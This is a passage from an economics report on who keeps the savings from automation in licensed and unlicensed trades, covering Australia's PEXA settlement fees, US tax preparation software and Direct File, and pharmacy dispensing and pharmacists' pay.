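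The tribunal singled out transfers because nothing about their cost justifies the high fee. PEXA set its first prices by comparison with paper conveyancing, then still the normal method, and annual inflation increases preserved the pattern. The company has told the tribunal that it can't identify the cost of particular types of transaction. A buyer therefore pays twice as much as the buyer's bank to use the same platform. The table shows an ordinary sale in New South Wales, using the amounts in the tribunal's report and in IPART's *Draft recommendations for ELNO service fees* (2026).

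| Who pays PEXA | Fee in 2026–27 | Proposed fee, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $146.30 | $92.71 |
| Seller | $146.30 | $92.71 |
| Buyer's bank, for the new mortgage | $73.04 | $73.04 |
| Seller's bank, for ending the old one | $54.01 | $54.01 |
| Total | $419.65 | $312.47 |

Buyers and sellers now pay 70 percent of the total, and the whole of the proposed reduction would go to them.

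The draft may be generous to PEXA because it bases its calculation on the company's actual costs. Consultants advising the tribunal found that a newly built, efficient platform would cost less to run, but the tribunal did not use that estimate because the hypothetical platform had a different structure.

### PEXA's reply

At the tribunal's public hearing in July, PEXA (2026) objected that the method suits pipes and power lines, not a digital business with few physical assets, and that the asset base was materially understated. The company says it has spent more than $650 million on building and maintaining the platform and the market for it. Before the draft came out, PEXA (2026) had argued that its asset base should be consistent with its current prices, because the tribunal's 2019 review had found those prices reasonable. Under that approach the tribunal could never find prices too high,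 since any price would justify the asset base needed to support it. The market has also changed since 2019, when the platform still competed with paper.

The size of the asset base is a more serious dispute, because there is no settled Australian precedent for valuing a platform like this. Morningstar's analysts believe a reasonable figure would be about twice the tribunal's, according to *PXA*, an investment research page. Doubling the tribunal's figure would add about $24 million a year to the allowed return and would also increase depreciation. According to Market Matters, an investment newsletter, PEXA estimates that the draft would cost it about $70 million a year in revenue, so the higher valuation would remove at least a third of the proposed cut.

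The 20 percent excess also depends on the forecast of transactions. The tribunal assumed a steady volume of about 4.2 million a year, but PEXA (2026) told investors in August that it expected a fall. If volumes fell by 10 percent and costs hardly changed, about half of the excess would disappear for as long as the housing market stayed weak. The tribunal has suggested a mechanism for dealing with such forecasting errors, but it would apply only from the next review.

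PEXA's chief executive, Russell Cohen, also told Mitchell (2026), in *NSW's PEXA price cut risks killing Australian tech jobs*, that saving $50 on a house purchase does nothing for affordability and that the company would have to limit its investment. The first point is true but irrelevant, because a fee can be too high even if it is a small part of the price of a house. As for the second, the tribunal's draft allows $36 million to $39 million a year for capital spending, compared with the more than $34 million PEXA says it now invests.

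The company's shares fell 21 percent on news of the draft. The tribunal then postponed its final report, which was due to reach the New South Wales minister by 30 October 2026, according to PEXA's *Revision of timeline for IPART's ELNO fee review* (2026). On 11 November Morningstar's analysts still described the asset base as a proposal. The final report goes next to the council of land registrars, which may take several months to consult and decide, so the current fees remain in force.

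### Dividing the saving

PEXA (2025) told a parliamentary inquiry that its platform brings net productivity gains of $390 million a year, compared with about $316 million in fees. If the $390 million is what users keep after paying those fees, the total saving is $706 million and the platform receives 45 percent of it. If the fees must still be deducted from the $390 million, the platform receives 81 percent. Both percentages rely on PEXA's own estimate of the gain.

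Most of the platform's share pays for staff, security and software. Only the roughly $70 million a year that the tribunal would remove looks like rent, and that amount would be smaller if the tribunal accepted a larger asset base. PEXA therefore takes much less of the saving than the software seller in the earlier model, which has no rivals and charges up to the whole saving. This is because of the price cap and because PEXA had to set its first prices low enough to persuade banks and conveyancers to abandon paper.

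Banks save staff time on every sale and refinancing, but there is no public figure for how much. Subtracting the conveyancers' $89 million from PEXA's $390 million would leave about $300 million for banks, government agencies and everyone else. The two estimates come from different years and methods, so this is only a rough upper limit on the banks' gain. Banks could have passed some of that gain on through cheaper mortgages, but no study has measured whether they did. Commonwealth Bank also benefits from PEXA's profits as a shareholder.

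One gain for home buyers and sellers is reliability. Practitioners told Deloitte Access Economics that, on average, the platform had made delayed settlements less frequent. PEXA reports that technical incidents caused 576 of about 1.2 million property transactions to miss their scheduled date in a year. Buyers and sellers also pay the platform directly, and the tribunal judged that the fee was higher than necessary.

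The largest unknown is what happened to conveyancers' own fees. PEXA asserts that the savings ultimately reach consumers. That is plausible because around 12,000 businesses did conveyancing in 2018 and demand hardly responds to price. Conveyancing was also already one of the less profitable services that law firms sold. But the claim can't be confirmed without a record of what clients paid before and after the change.

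Australia would be a good place to test whether entry rules decide who keeps the saving, because its states use the same platform but have different licensing rules. In 2018 only lawyers could do conveyancing in Queensland, while New South Wales and Victoria also had licensed conveyancers. If entry rules do decide it, fees should have fallen further in New South Wales and Victoria than in Queensland as each state moved online. Researchers would need clients' bills from all three states, collected the way Domberger and Sherr collected theirs.

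## Tax preparation software: automation in a mostly unlicensed trade

Australia's settlement platform saved time in work that only lawyers and licensed conveyancers could do for clients. In most American states, by contrast, anyone may prepare other people's tax returns for pay, without training or an exam. Software has been taking over the arithmetic and the forms since the 1980s. Taxpayers received some of the gains, but the largest software company kept a good deal of them, and for years an agreement with the government helped it do so. If licensing were the main thing that let incumbents keep the gains from new technology, taxpayers should have received nearly all of them.

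### Who may prepare a return

Only accountants, lawyers and *enrolled agents* (tax specialists licensed by the federal government) may represent any client in a dispute with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, but preparing a tax return does not require any of these licences.

In 2011 the IRS tried to require unlicensed paid preparers, some 600,000 to 700,000 people, to pass an exam, pay an annual fee and take 15 hours of classes a year. H&R Block, the largest chain, supported the rules, which would have cost a chain less per return than they would have cost someone working alone for three months a year. Three independent preparers sued, with lawyers from the Institute for Justice. A district court stopped the rules in January 2013, and the appeals court agreed in *Loving v. IRS* (2014). Kavanaugh's opinion held that an 1884 statute letting the Treasury regulate people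 who represent others before it didn't cover preparers, because someone who fills in a form for a client isn't representing anybody.

After the appeal, the IRS (2013) updated its statement on the case to say that it would keep working on preparers' competence. It then set up a voluntary programme of classes, a form of certification. Only Congress can restore the compulsory version. Members have introduced several bills to do so, but none had advanced by March 2024, according to *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has recommended such a law since 2014.

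### What Oregon's licence does

A few states regulate tax preparers. Oregon has two levels of licence, according to Accounting Today's *Study results boost preparer registration movement*. The lower licence requires classes and an exam, and the higher licence requires work experience and a second exam. California requires classes, registration and a bond (a guarantee that can compensate wronged clients), but no exam. Both states exempt accountants and lawyers.

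GAO's *Tax Preparers* (2008) is the main comparison of Oregon and California, and it used 2001 returns that the IRS had checked in detail. After adjusting for other differences, it found that Oregon returns were more likely to be accurate than returns in the rest of the country, and California returns were less likely to be. The average Oregon return needed a correction about $250 smaller than the average elsewhere, which amounted to about $390 million more tax paid in the state.

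This doesn't prove that the licence was the cause, because GAO compared states at a single point in time and Oregonians may be more careful taxpayers. California's result is also evidence against regulation in general, though it would fit with an exam mattering more than classes.

The $250 also went to the Treasury, not to the client. Fees are harder to compare between states than errors, because preparers often charge by the form and some states have more complicated returns. The National Society of Accountants, a trade body, put the average fee for a simple return at $220 in 2020. As a rough estimate, if a licence raised that by 15 percent, the wage premium that Kleiner and Soltas found for licences generally, the client would pay $33 more. The government would gain far more than that from better returns. The client would pay both a higher fee and a higher tax bill, which may help explain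 why taxpayers haven't campaigned for licensing.

Clients lose money when a preparer's mistake makes their refund too small. In 2006 GAO staff posed as customers at 19 outlets of commercial chains, and all 19 returns contained errors. The errors ranged from a refund nearly $2,000 too large to one more than $1,700 too small, GAO later told Congress. When GAO repeated the exercise in a limited 2014 study, only two of 19 preparers got the refund right. Nineteen visits are too few to establish a national error rate. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, a February 2026 GAO report found that unregulated preparers sometimes make errors at a higher rate than people who do their own taxes. People with complicated taxes are more likely to pay for help, though, which could explain some of the difference.

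### Software replaced pencil and paper

In the early 1990s, paid preparers handled about half of individual returns, and nearly everyone else filled out their own by hand. The preparers' share rose to about 60 percent in the mid-2000s, even as TurboTax and similar programs spread, and then declined gradually. It was still more than half in fiscal 2024, according to TheTaxBook's *GAO Report on Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026). People now prepare roughly four in ten returns with software at home and almost none by hand. So over three decades, home software mostly saved time for people who would have done their own taxes anyway.

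Preparers also adopted software, so each return took them less time. Under the open-entry model, their fees should have fallen about as much as their costs. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for tax preparation and accounting fees has risen faster than overall consumer prices since the 1990s. The index can miss part of consumers' gain, because someone who switches from a $220 preparer to a $60 program pays much less, but the preparer's fee, which the index tracks, doesn't change.

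Fees didn't fall partly because Congress added credits and deductions, which made returns more complicated as software sped up the work. Clients also find it hard to shop around. Many offices name the fee only after finishing the return, and many take it out of the refund, so the client never pays it directly. Clients who judge a preparer by the size of the refund may also prefer an expensive office that claims deductions aggressively.

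There is little evidence that the preparers themselves grew rich. More than 700,000 people hold the identification number that the IRS requires of anyone who prepares returns for pay, and newcomers can get one at little cost. The federal wage survey leaves out the self-employed, who are a large part of the trade, so there is no good long-run record of preparers' earnings. As with the estate agents in the earlier section, easy entry and sticky prices would probably lead to more practitioners with fewer clients each.

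Professional tax preparers spend a small part of what their clients pay them on software. Intuit's software for professionals brought in $278 million in the three months to April 2026, the height of the tax season, while its TurboTax business brought in $4.4 billion (Intuit, 2026). Intuit is only one of several companies that sell to professionals, but its sales to them are far below the roughly $37 billion a year that it estimates Americans spend on assisted tax preparation. Professional preparers can compare products and switch, which households do less readily.

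### Electronic filing and the earned income tax credit

Automation also changed who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, who must file a return to get it. More than 18 million people received the credit in 2002, but many who qualified did not claim it. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches (2007), in *Electronic filing, tax preparers and participation in the Earned Income Tax Credit*, used differences in when states introduced electronic filing of state returns and found that more residents claimed the credit when their state did so.

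Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches attribute much of this to the tax preparation industry. Electronic filing brought refunds sooner and made it easier for preparers to sell loans against them, so low-income clients became worth pursuing. Preparers sought out these clients for the fees, without any official asking them to, and the clients received a credit worth far more than the fee.

The fee still took a noticeable part of the credit. Two think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Progressive Policy Institute, estimated that tax preparation and related services cost recipients $1.75 billion of their refunds. In Washington, D.C., preparers' charges took 10 percent of the average recipient's credit. Preparers' offices clustered in poor neighbourhoods where many families claimed the credit.

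Free help can bring in the same people without that charge, though on a smaller scale. In a large field experiment reported in *Tax Filing and Take-Up*, the IRS sent people letters about free tax preparation. The letters raised filing modestly, and a large share of the new filers claimed the credit.

### Free File

By 2002 software had made the cost of one more electronic return close to zero, and the government considered offering its own free program. Instead the IRS signed an agreement with the Free File Alliance, a group of software companies. The companies would offer free filing to at least the 60 percent of taxpayers with the lowest incomes, and the IRS would not build a competing service.

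The agreement soon limited competition between the companies as well. TaxACT, a small rival, began offering free federal returns to everyone through Free File, and other members followed. About 5 million people used the programme in 2005. Larger companies objected, and the next version of the agreement barred members from offering Free File to more than 70 percent of taxpayers. TaxACT moved its offer to its own website. H&R Block later tried to buy TaxACT, but in 2011 a federal court blocked the merger, which would have left two firms with most of the market.

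Use of the programme then fell and stayed low. In the 2019 season about 104 million people were eligible and 2.5 million used it, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Another 14 million eligible people probably paid a fee to a participating company. The news organisation ProPublica estimated that the companies earned around $1 billion from them, or about $70 each.

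Switching programs halfway through a return is inconvenient, which helps explain why people who could have filed for free paid. Intuit ran two free products with similar names. The one it advertised covered only simple returns, while the one it offered through Free File also covered complicated ones. Someone with a little freelance income could start in the advertised version, spend an hour entering figures and then learn that they had to pay for a form they needed. The Free File version would have included that form for free, but ProPublica found in 2019 that Intuit had added code to that version's page to keep it out of search results.

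At the end of that year the IRS banned this practice and dropped its promise not to compete. H&R Block left the programme in 2020 and Intuit in 2021. In 2022 Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to settle claims by all fifty states and the District of Columbia. About 4.4 million customers shared the money, and most received around $30.

This contract gave the tax software companies part of the protection that a licence gives, and customers' reluctance to start over gave them another part. Neither was as strong as a licence. TaxACT could still sell its product, and the IRS dropped its promise after 17 years by amending a document, which is much easier than repealing a licensing law.

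### Direct File

After the IRS dropped its promise not to offer its own filing service, Congress funded a study of one in 2022, and the IRS tested Direct File in early 2024. Direct File was a free website for people with fairly simple returns. The IRS accepted 140,803 Direct File returns from 12 states in the first season and 296,531 from 25 states in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States | 12 | 25 |
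| Returns accepted | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Cost to the government | $24.6 million | about $41 million |
| Cost per return | $175 | $138 |

The IRS estimated that users of the first version saved $5.6 million in preparation fees, or $40 each. On those figures, Direct File cost the public more than four times what its users saved. But most of the cost went to building the software and did not depend on the number of users. If the $41 million had covered 5 million users, as many as Free File had in its best year, the cost would have been about $8 a return, plus extra customer support. It is unclear whether Direct File could have attracted that many users, since it covered only some kinds of income and only half the states.

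The Trump administration ended Direct File, the IRS's own filing service. In November 2025 the IRS told the states that the service would not be available for the 2026 season, and the Treasury argued that private companies could do the job better and at lower cost. Intuit and H&R Block had lobbied against government filing for two decades. The lobbying probably mattered, but the public record doesn't show how much, because the administration also wanted to cut the IRS generally and the service had a high cost per user. Intuit regards government filing as a threat, and its list of risks for investors includes "potential governmental encroachment in our tax business".

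### The companies' reply

Intuit has argued that Direct File was unnecessary because free private filing already existed. It also says an agency that collects taxes and audits taxpayers shouldn't prepare their returns, because the agency has no incentive to find them deductions. Intuit settled with the states without admitting wrongdoing, and says it left Free File because the programme's rules stopped it from improving its products.

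These arguments have some merit. About 8 million people used TurboTax without paying in 2025, many times the number who used Direct File. Government software might well miss a deduction that a paid program would look for, though someone with one employer and no house usually has few to find. The conflict of interest also matters less because nobody had to use Direct File. The arguments are weakest on the 14 million people who paid for a service they could have had free. If they had known about the free version and preferred the paid one, Intuit would have had no reason to hide the free page from search engines.

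### The 2026 season

In the first season without Direct File, the number of people using TurboTax for free fell from 8 million to about 7 million. Revenue per user rose about 11 percent, mainly because more customers paid for human help or a faster refund. Total online users fell about 2 percent.

Intuit lost customers at the low-priced end of the market. Its finance chief told Fortune (2026) that the company was weak among people earning under $50,000 who do their own taxes, and described them as highly price-sensitive. In Intuit's *Third-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), chief executive Sasan Goodarzi said, "We lost on price." By August, price had become the main reason customers left, according to Intuit's *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026).

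Intuit then chose to earn less from each new do-it-yourself customer to win more of them. Its forecast for the next year fell short of what investors expected, and its shares dropped about 9 percent in after-hours trading, as Estrada (2026) reported in *Intuit hits a record milestone of $20 billion in revenue*. In October it launched Credit Karma Tax, which is free for federal returns of any complexity and costs $15 for a state return. The price includes AI help, according to Bacudo (2026) in *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing*. A tax expert's review of the finished return costs $39 at launch, and Intuit pays any penalty and interest caused by a calculation error.

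Competition set those prices. FreeTaxUSA, a cheaper rival, has long charged nothing for federal returns and around $15 for state ones. Credit Karma, a credit-score company, also had a free tax product, called Credit Karma Tax. Before Intuit could buy the company in 2020, the Justice Department made it sell that product to the payments company Square, because its price of zero was holding down TurboTax's prices. Six years later, Intuit launched a free product under the same name to win back the customers it had lost.

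AI probably adds to the pressure. A chatbot can already answer many tax questions, and a new company doesn't need a licence to build a complete filing service around one. The Miami Herald reported that investors worried such companies would take TurboTax's customers with the simplest returns. Analysts at Morgan Stanley replied that TurboTax still had customers' trust, last year's data and a direct connection for importing tax forms. Those advantages make it inconvenient to leave, but the season's losses suggest that they matter less to people on low incomes, who are more likely to notice a $60 fee.

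Intuit's revenue growth came from human help. Revenue from TurboTax Live, in which an expert advises the customer or does the whole return, grew by 36 percent to $2.8 billion and now makes up more than half of TurboTax's revenue. Live's share was 11 percentage points lower the year before, so revenue from the rest of TurboTax must have fallen from about $2.9 billion to about $2.5 billion. Much of that decline came from customers switching to Live, since more than three quarters of new Live customers came from TurboTax's do-it-yourself products.

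Intuit says AI lets its experts serve more people, and it competes with local offices on price. So far little of that saving shows up in what Live customers pay. Their number grew by 38 percent and revenue from them by 36 percent, so the average customer paid only about 1 percent less, and one-time offers may account for that. Intuit also told investors that AI efficiencies had helped its profits, announced that it would cut 17 percent of its staff, and spent $1.6 billion in one quarter buying back its own shares. Its operating profit for the year was about 27 percent of revenue, a figure that includes its accounting software for businesses.

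These results suggest that tax software and a human preparer are different products, although the law treats them alike. Software alone became nearly free once rivals could offer it, and people with simple returns gained most. Customers kept paying for a person to review the return, sign it and take responsibility for it, although most states don't require that person to have any qualification. Goodarzi told investors that customers spend at least seven times as much on accounting and tax experts as on software alone. Some of what doctors and lawyers charge may likewise be the price of having somebody to hold responsible, and customers would still pay that part if licensing were abolished.

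Intuit can also make money from customers who file free with Credit Karma Tax. It wants them to take its loans, bank accounts and credit card offers, and says that people who use both TurboTax and Credit Karma bring in about twice as much revenue as those who use only one. Part of the $60 a customer saves on filing could therefore go back to Intuit as commission on a loan, and this won't show up in the price of tax software.

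## Pharmacy: automated dispensing, technicians and pharmacists' pay

Unlike tax preparers, American pharmacists need a licence to work in any state, and they usually take a six-year course to get one. Pharmacies have nevertheless automated much of their work. For decades, pharmacists' pay still rose faster than pay in almost every other health profession. Over the past ten years, their lead has shrunk and thousands of pharmacies have closed. Much of the savings from faster dispensing seems to have gone to the insurers and public programmes that pay for the drugs.

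### From counting trays to robot centres

A pharmacist filling a prescription by hand checks the dose and any interactions with the patient's other medicines, counts tablets on a tray, labels the bottle and explains the treatment. Machines have taken over parts of this work one at a time. Counting machines replaced the tray, robots now fill and label bottles, and software compares each new prescription with the patient's record and warns of interactions. In *central filling*, one site prepares bottles for many shops. Mail-order pharmacies send medicines directly to patients.

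Walgreens, one of the two remaining national drugstore chains, opened its first robot centre in 2021. The centres handle drugs that patients take for long-term conditions and don't need the same day. Technicians load the canisters, robots fill the bottles and pharmacists verify them, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). The centres fill about 40 percent of prescriptions at the stores they serve, while store staff still fill urgent orders and controlled drugs, according to Chain Store Age. Walgreens paused the expansion in 2023 to fix performance problems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Walgreens expands use of robots to fill prescriptions, cut costs*, and later resumed it.

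According to Entrepreneur, Walgreens says the centres had saved it $500 million by May 2025 and lowered costs by close to 13 percent. They were then filling about 170 million prescriptions a year. Even if the whole saving came from one year at that volume, it would be less than $3 a prescription, and the centres had been running for four years. Part of the saving came from holding less stock, so the saving in labour was smaller still.

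### How a limit on technicians changes the value of a machine

Pharmacy technicians usually need only a high school diploma and some training on the job. Minnesota's law, which is typical, lets them do any task that doesn't require a pharmacist's professional judgement, under a pharmacist's direct supervision. The pharmacist is responsible for all their work. In most states a pharmacist must also make the final check of each filled prescription.

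Many states also cap the number of technicians each pharmacist may supervise. A table in the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Pharmacist Workload Advisory Committee Meeting Background Materials* (2021) listed caps of six in Colorado, three in Alabama, and one for the first pharmacist on duty in an ordinary community pharmacy in California, with no limit in Alaska or Arizona.

Suppose a technician can prepare 20 prescriptions an hour by hand, a free machine doubles that rate, and a pharmacist can check at most 60 an hour. These figures are hypothetical. Actual pay averages about $68 an hour for pharmacists, and the median technician earned $22 an hour in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pharmacy Technicians*.

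| Staff working with one pharmacist | Prescriptions per hour | Wages per prescription |
|---|---|---|
| One technician, by hand | 20 | $4.50 |
| Three technicians, by hand | 60 | $2.23 |
| One technician with a machine | 40 | $2.25 |
| Two technicians with machines | 60 | $1.87 |

Where the law allows only one technician per pharmacist, a dispensing machine halves the wage cost of a prescription. Where it allows three, the machine saves only 36 cents, because lower-paid technicians were already doing the filling. A limit on technicians therefore keeps more pharmacists employed per prescription, but it also gives owners a stronger reason to buy machines, which don't count towards the limit. Faster filling can't bring the wage cost below $1.13 a prescription, the cost of the pharmacist's check.

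States have mostly been loosening these limits. Between 2016 and about 2021, nine relaxed them and four abolished them, while only Tennessee appears to have tightened its rule, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. A 2026 Minnesota bill would remove the state's limit of three. Mississippi's *Senate Bill 2552* (2026) would have introduced a limit but died in committee.

Supporters of the limits argue that one pharmacist can't properly check the work of many people. This is hard to test by comparing states, because most don't require pharmacies to report mistakes. A pharmacist who presented to the California State Board of Pharmacy in June 2025 thought that advances in technology left room for a looser limit, but that there might be valid reasons to keep some limit.

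### Why pay rose as pharmacists became interchangeable

Goldin and Katz (2016), in *A Most Egalitarian Profession*, traced pharmacists' pay and hours over half a century and identified three changes that transformed the job. Chains and hospitals replaced independent shops as the main employers. Computer records and drug insurance let any pharmacist take over a colleague's work. And drug companies began making standard products that pharmacists had once mixed themselves, so the skill of a particular pharmacist mattered less.

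The biggest change was in ownership, as the share of pharmacists who were self-employed fell from 40 percent in 1966 to about 5 percent around 2010. In 1970 the self-employed earned about 17 percent more than employees who worked the same hours, but by 2010 they earned no more. Profits that had gone to pharmacists who owned their shops increasingly went to the shareholders of chains.

Interchangeability benefited employees because a pharmacist who can hand over a customer in the middle of the day can work part-time without becoming less useful per hour. Around 1980, part-time pharmacists on hourly pay earned roughly 13 percent less per hour than full-time ones. By the 2000s that penalty had almost disappeared. Women's median full-time pay rose from 66 percent of men's in 1970 to 92 percent in 2010, and women's share of the profession rose from 8 percent in 1960 to more than half.

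After adjusting for hours and self-employment, male pharmacists went from earning about 7 percent less than comparable college graduates in 1970 to about 50 percent more around 2010, even though pharmacists are easy to replace. Goldin and Katz attribute the rise to an ageing population, new drugs and Medicare's drug coverage, which increased demand for pharmacists faster than schools could train them.

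In the earlier model, where the number of practitioners is fixed, faster dispensing alone should have lowered pay, because patients don't take more pills when a pharmacy fills bottles faster. Growth in the market more than offset this, and the licence kept employers from hiring people with less training to meet the extra demand. In 1997, during the boom, the profession's accrediting body also began requiring a six-year doctorate for entry instead of a five-year degree.

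Chain pharmacists did more work for their pay, filling about 160 prescriptions a day in 2004, compared with 125 to 138 for employees of independent pharmacies. The survey can't separate the effect of machines on this difference from that of pressure to work faster. Chain pharmacists were also less satisfied with their jobs.

### Since the mid-2010s

Pharmacy schools eventually caught up with demand, awarding 58 percent more degrees in 2010 than in 2000, but the job market their graduates entered later stopped growing. A decade ago pharmacists earned about 54 percent more than the average health practitioner. By May 2025 they earned 30 percent more, according to Drug Channels (2026), a trade publication that analyses federal wage data. Pharmacists' average salary was $140,920, up 2.7 percent in a year when prices rose 2.4 percent.

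Retail pharmacies, including mail-order ones, employed 162,000 pharmacists, 14 percent fewer than at the 2017 peak. Hospitals employed 102,000, at higher average pay, and were still hiring. Americans fill more prescriptions than they did in 2017, so each retail pharmacist probably handles more of them. Robots and store closures could both account for that, and the employment figures don't separate their effects.

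The United States has almost 8,000 fewer retail pharmacies than in 2018 (Platt 2026, *The K-Shaped Pharmacy Shakeout*). Revenue from dispensing reached a record $751 billion in 2025, but most of the growth came from expensive specialty drugs, which ordinary pharmacies seldom dispense. About 90 percent of retail prescriptions are for generics. The insurer and patient together might pay a pharmacy $25 for a generic prescription, including the cost of the drug, and that amount keeps falling.

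Any savings from automation have not made running a drugstore lucrative, even for chains, which might have been expected to profit most because they can spread the cost of a robot centre over thousands of stores. From 2010 to 2025 CVS and Walgreens announced the purchase of more than 6,000 locations from smaller rivals, according to Drug Channels (2026). But the two have closed nearly 3,000 stores since 2018, and Rite Aid, once the third national chain, has gone out of business. Chains accounted for 62 percent of pharmacy closures in 2025, according to *Preferred Networks and pharmacy access in Part D* (Diwan and Suzuki 2026), a presentation to the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

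### Why the customer's price says little

Most American patients pay a fixed charge for a generic drug, so a pharmacy whose costs fall keeps the saving until its next contract, as medical practices do. That contract is usually with a *pharmacy benefit manager*, a company that runs drug coverage for insurers and employers and decides what the pharmacy receives for the drug and for dispensing it.

The *dispensing fee*, meant to pay for that work, is also a poor guide. Private plans often pay a fee of less than $1, although pharmacies may earn some margin on the drug itself, according to the *Survey of the Cost of Dispensing a Prescription* (2025), which the accounting firm Myers and Stauffer carried out for Idaho. In Medicare's drug programme the fee averages $0.65, according to an opinion article in Pharmacy Times (2026).

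Surveys of pharmacies' dispensing costs, which include staff, rent, containers and other overheads but not the drug, are more informative. In 2013 The MPI Group found an average of $10.55 per prescription across 19,179 pharmacies. Myers and Stauffer's *Survey of the Average Cost of Dispensing a Medicaid Prescription* (2024) found $10.61 in Ohio, of which about 65 percent was labour. General prices rose by about a third between the surveys, so if the two are comparable, the real cost fell by roughly a quarter.

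That is probably too generous, because the surveys cover different places and use different methods. Idaho's average was $12.34. The Kentucky Department of Insurance (2026) found $16.31 from a sample of about 200 pharmacies, which would mean a real increase. The Ohio report is better evidence because the same firm has surveyed several states repeatedly since 2010. The firm usually found little or no increase in costs even though wages rose, which it attributes to greater efficiency. But in Ohio's latest survey, costs rose by 10 to 16 percent on some of the main measures, which the firm partly blames on inflation.

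Larger pharmacies also spend less to dispense each prescription. Ohio pharmacies that filled fewer than 50,000 prescriptions a year spent $15.85 on each, and those that filled 100,000 or more spent $9.86. A closure can therefore lower the average cost of dispensing without anyone buying a machine, because the customers move to a busier shop. Mail order is slightly cheaper than a shop. The 13 mail-order pharmacies surveyed in Idaho averaged $10.93 per prescription.

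Medicaid passes on changes in cost more directly than private insurance does. When states pay pharmacies directly, federal guidance tells them to base dispensing fees on pharmacies' costs, not on what pharmacies accept from benefit managers, according to NCPA's *CMS releases additional details instructing states on determining Medicaid pharmacy dispensing fees* (2025). North Carolina kept its fee at $10.24 after a survey found that efficiency had offset higher wages, according to NC Medicaid's *Cost of Dispensing Survey* (2025). While the fee stays the same, inflation lowers its real cost to taxpayers every year. If pharmacies had kept the savings from efficiency, the fee would have had to rise with wages.

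Pharmacies want the law to guarantee them a similar fee in private insurance. PCMA, the benefit managers' trade body, estimates in *Dispensing Fee Mandates Increase Drug Spending; Here Is the Data* that a $10.50 fee on every commercial prescription would add almost $16 billion to drug spending in its first year. PCMA has an interest in a high estimate, but the figure gives some idea of how much money depends on who sets the fee.

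Customers who pay the full price themselves can see a saving directly. In 2006 Walmart began selling many generics at $4 for a month's supply, and other chains followed. Since $4 was less than the average cost of dispensing, Walmart presumably counted on those customers buying other things too.

### Who lost a nearby pharmacy

Benefit managers also steer many patients to particular pharmacies. Most Medicare drug plans name some pharmacies as "preferred" and charge many patients less there. These pharmacies may accept lower payments in return for more customers. Plans give this status to about 66 percent of the chain pharmacies in their networks and 3 percent of the independents. USC Mann's *Pharmacies Excluded from Preferred Networks Face Much Higher Risk of Closure* reports that pharmacies without preferred status were much more likely to close.

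Even so, the number of independents grew by 1.4 percent between 2015 and 2025, while the number of chain stores fell by 14.1 percent, according to PCMA's *Independent Pharmacies Increase in 2026* (2026). New independents open about as fast as old ones fail, though often in other places.

Platt cites an estimate that a pharmacy closure in a rural postcode area leaves 54 percent of the pharmacy's patients without a convenient replacement, compared with 17 percent in metropolitan areas. A third of rural Medicare drug-plan members live in a postcode area with no pharmacy, up from 31 percent in 2018. That share overstates the problem, since many of them can drive to the next area, and only about 1 percent live in a county without a pharmacy. Mail order has not filled the gap so far. Its share of Medicare prescriptions stayed between 14.6 and 15.7 percent from 2018 to 2024.

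### Pharmacists and technicians both gain powers

As filling bottles became less valuable, pharmacists sought tasks that had belonged to doctors, much as nurse practitioners did. By 2009 every state let pharmacists give at least some vaccines. A California bill would let each pharmacist supervise up to three technicians instead of one, and would also let pharmacists supply more drugs and adjust treatment for chronic conditions on their own authority. It cleared a Senate committee by 10 votes to 0 in July 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California moves to ease pharmacy staffing limits*. The two changes complement each other because a pharmacist who supervises more technicians has more time for patients.

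The Cicero Institute's *Unlocking Pharmacist Innovation* argues for wider prescribing powers for pharmacists. It cites pharmacists in Britain, Canada and New Zealand who already prescribe, and randomised trials in which pharmacists managed heart disease risks better than doctors did. Such trials often add visits with a pharmacist to a patient's usual care, so part of the benefit may come from the extra attention. It is also unclear who would pay for this work, since a pharmacist earns nothing for adjusting a dose if the insurer pays only for the drugs dispensed.

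Some states let a technician, rather than a pharmacist, make the final check on another technician's work, usually in hospitals and after a pharmacist has judged the prescription appropriate. Hospital studies have generally found trained technicians about as accurate as pharmacists at checking that the right drug is in the right container. The studies did not measure whether the patient should have been taking the drug. In the example above, letting technicians make the final check would remove the $1.13 floor, and most of the saving would come from reducing pharmacists' hours.

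### Sweden ends its state monopoly

Sweden made a larger change in 2009, when it opened its pharmacy market to competition. Apoteket, a state-owned company, had run nearly all the country's pharmacies since the early 1970s, and the government sold about half of them to private owners. Owners didn't have to be pharmacists, but doctors and drug manufacturers could not own a pharmacy. A pharmacist still had to be on duty whenever a pharmacy was open. Other European countries have stricter ownership rules. Spain, for example, requires a pharmacist to own each pharmacy.

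The number of Swedish pharmacies rose from about 930 to around 1,300 within five years, and many were open on evenings and weekends. Most of the new ones opened in towns that already had a pharmacy, so people in remote areas gained least. A few chains soon owned most of the market, and one of the largest became part of a supermarket group.

Prices changed much less. A government agency sets the prices of subsidised prescription drugs and the pharmacies' margin on them, so owners couldn't compete by charging less for these. They could compete on the price of painkillers and other non-prescription drugs, which supermarkets began selling in 2009, but there is no clear evidence that those became cheaper. Customers got shorter trips and longer opening hours, as American patients did when nurse practitioners became independent. The government could have saved money by lowering the margin, but some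 of that money went into running more pharmacies.

### Who gained in each period

From about 1970 to the early 2010s, employed pharmacists gained most, and women more than men. The rise in pay is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Growing demand and a slow supply of graduates explain it better than productivity does. Independent owners lost the extra income that ownership used to bring. There is no consistent record of dispensing costs for those decades, so it is unknown how much of the early saving from counting machines and computer records reached customers.

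Since the mid-2010s the gains seem to have gone mainly to those who pay for the drugs (Medicaid, insurers and pharmacy benefit managers), judging by fairly flat dispensing costs, falling payments for generics and the closure of chain stores. It is much less clear how much the benefit managers kept and how much they passed on in lower premiums and charges. This is especially hard to judge because CVS owns one of the largest benefit managers, so it can lose money at the pharmacy counter and earn some of it back through the benefit manager.

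The licence didn't protect pharmacists' pay lead in this second period, although the law still required pharmacists to be present. Once schools produced enough graduates, the requirement guaranteed that pharmacies would hire some pharmacists, but it didn't make insurers pay more for their work.

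## Court and legislative records: how licensed professions have met rival technology

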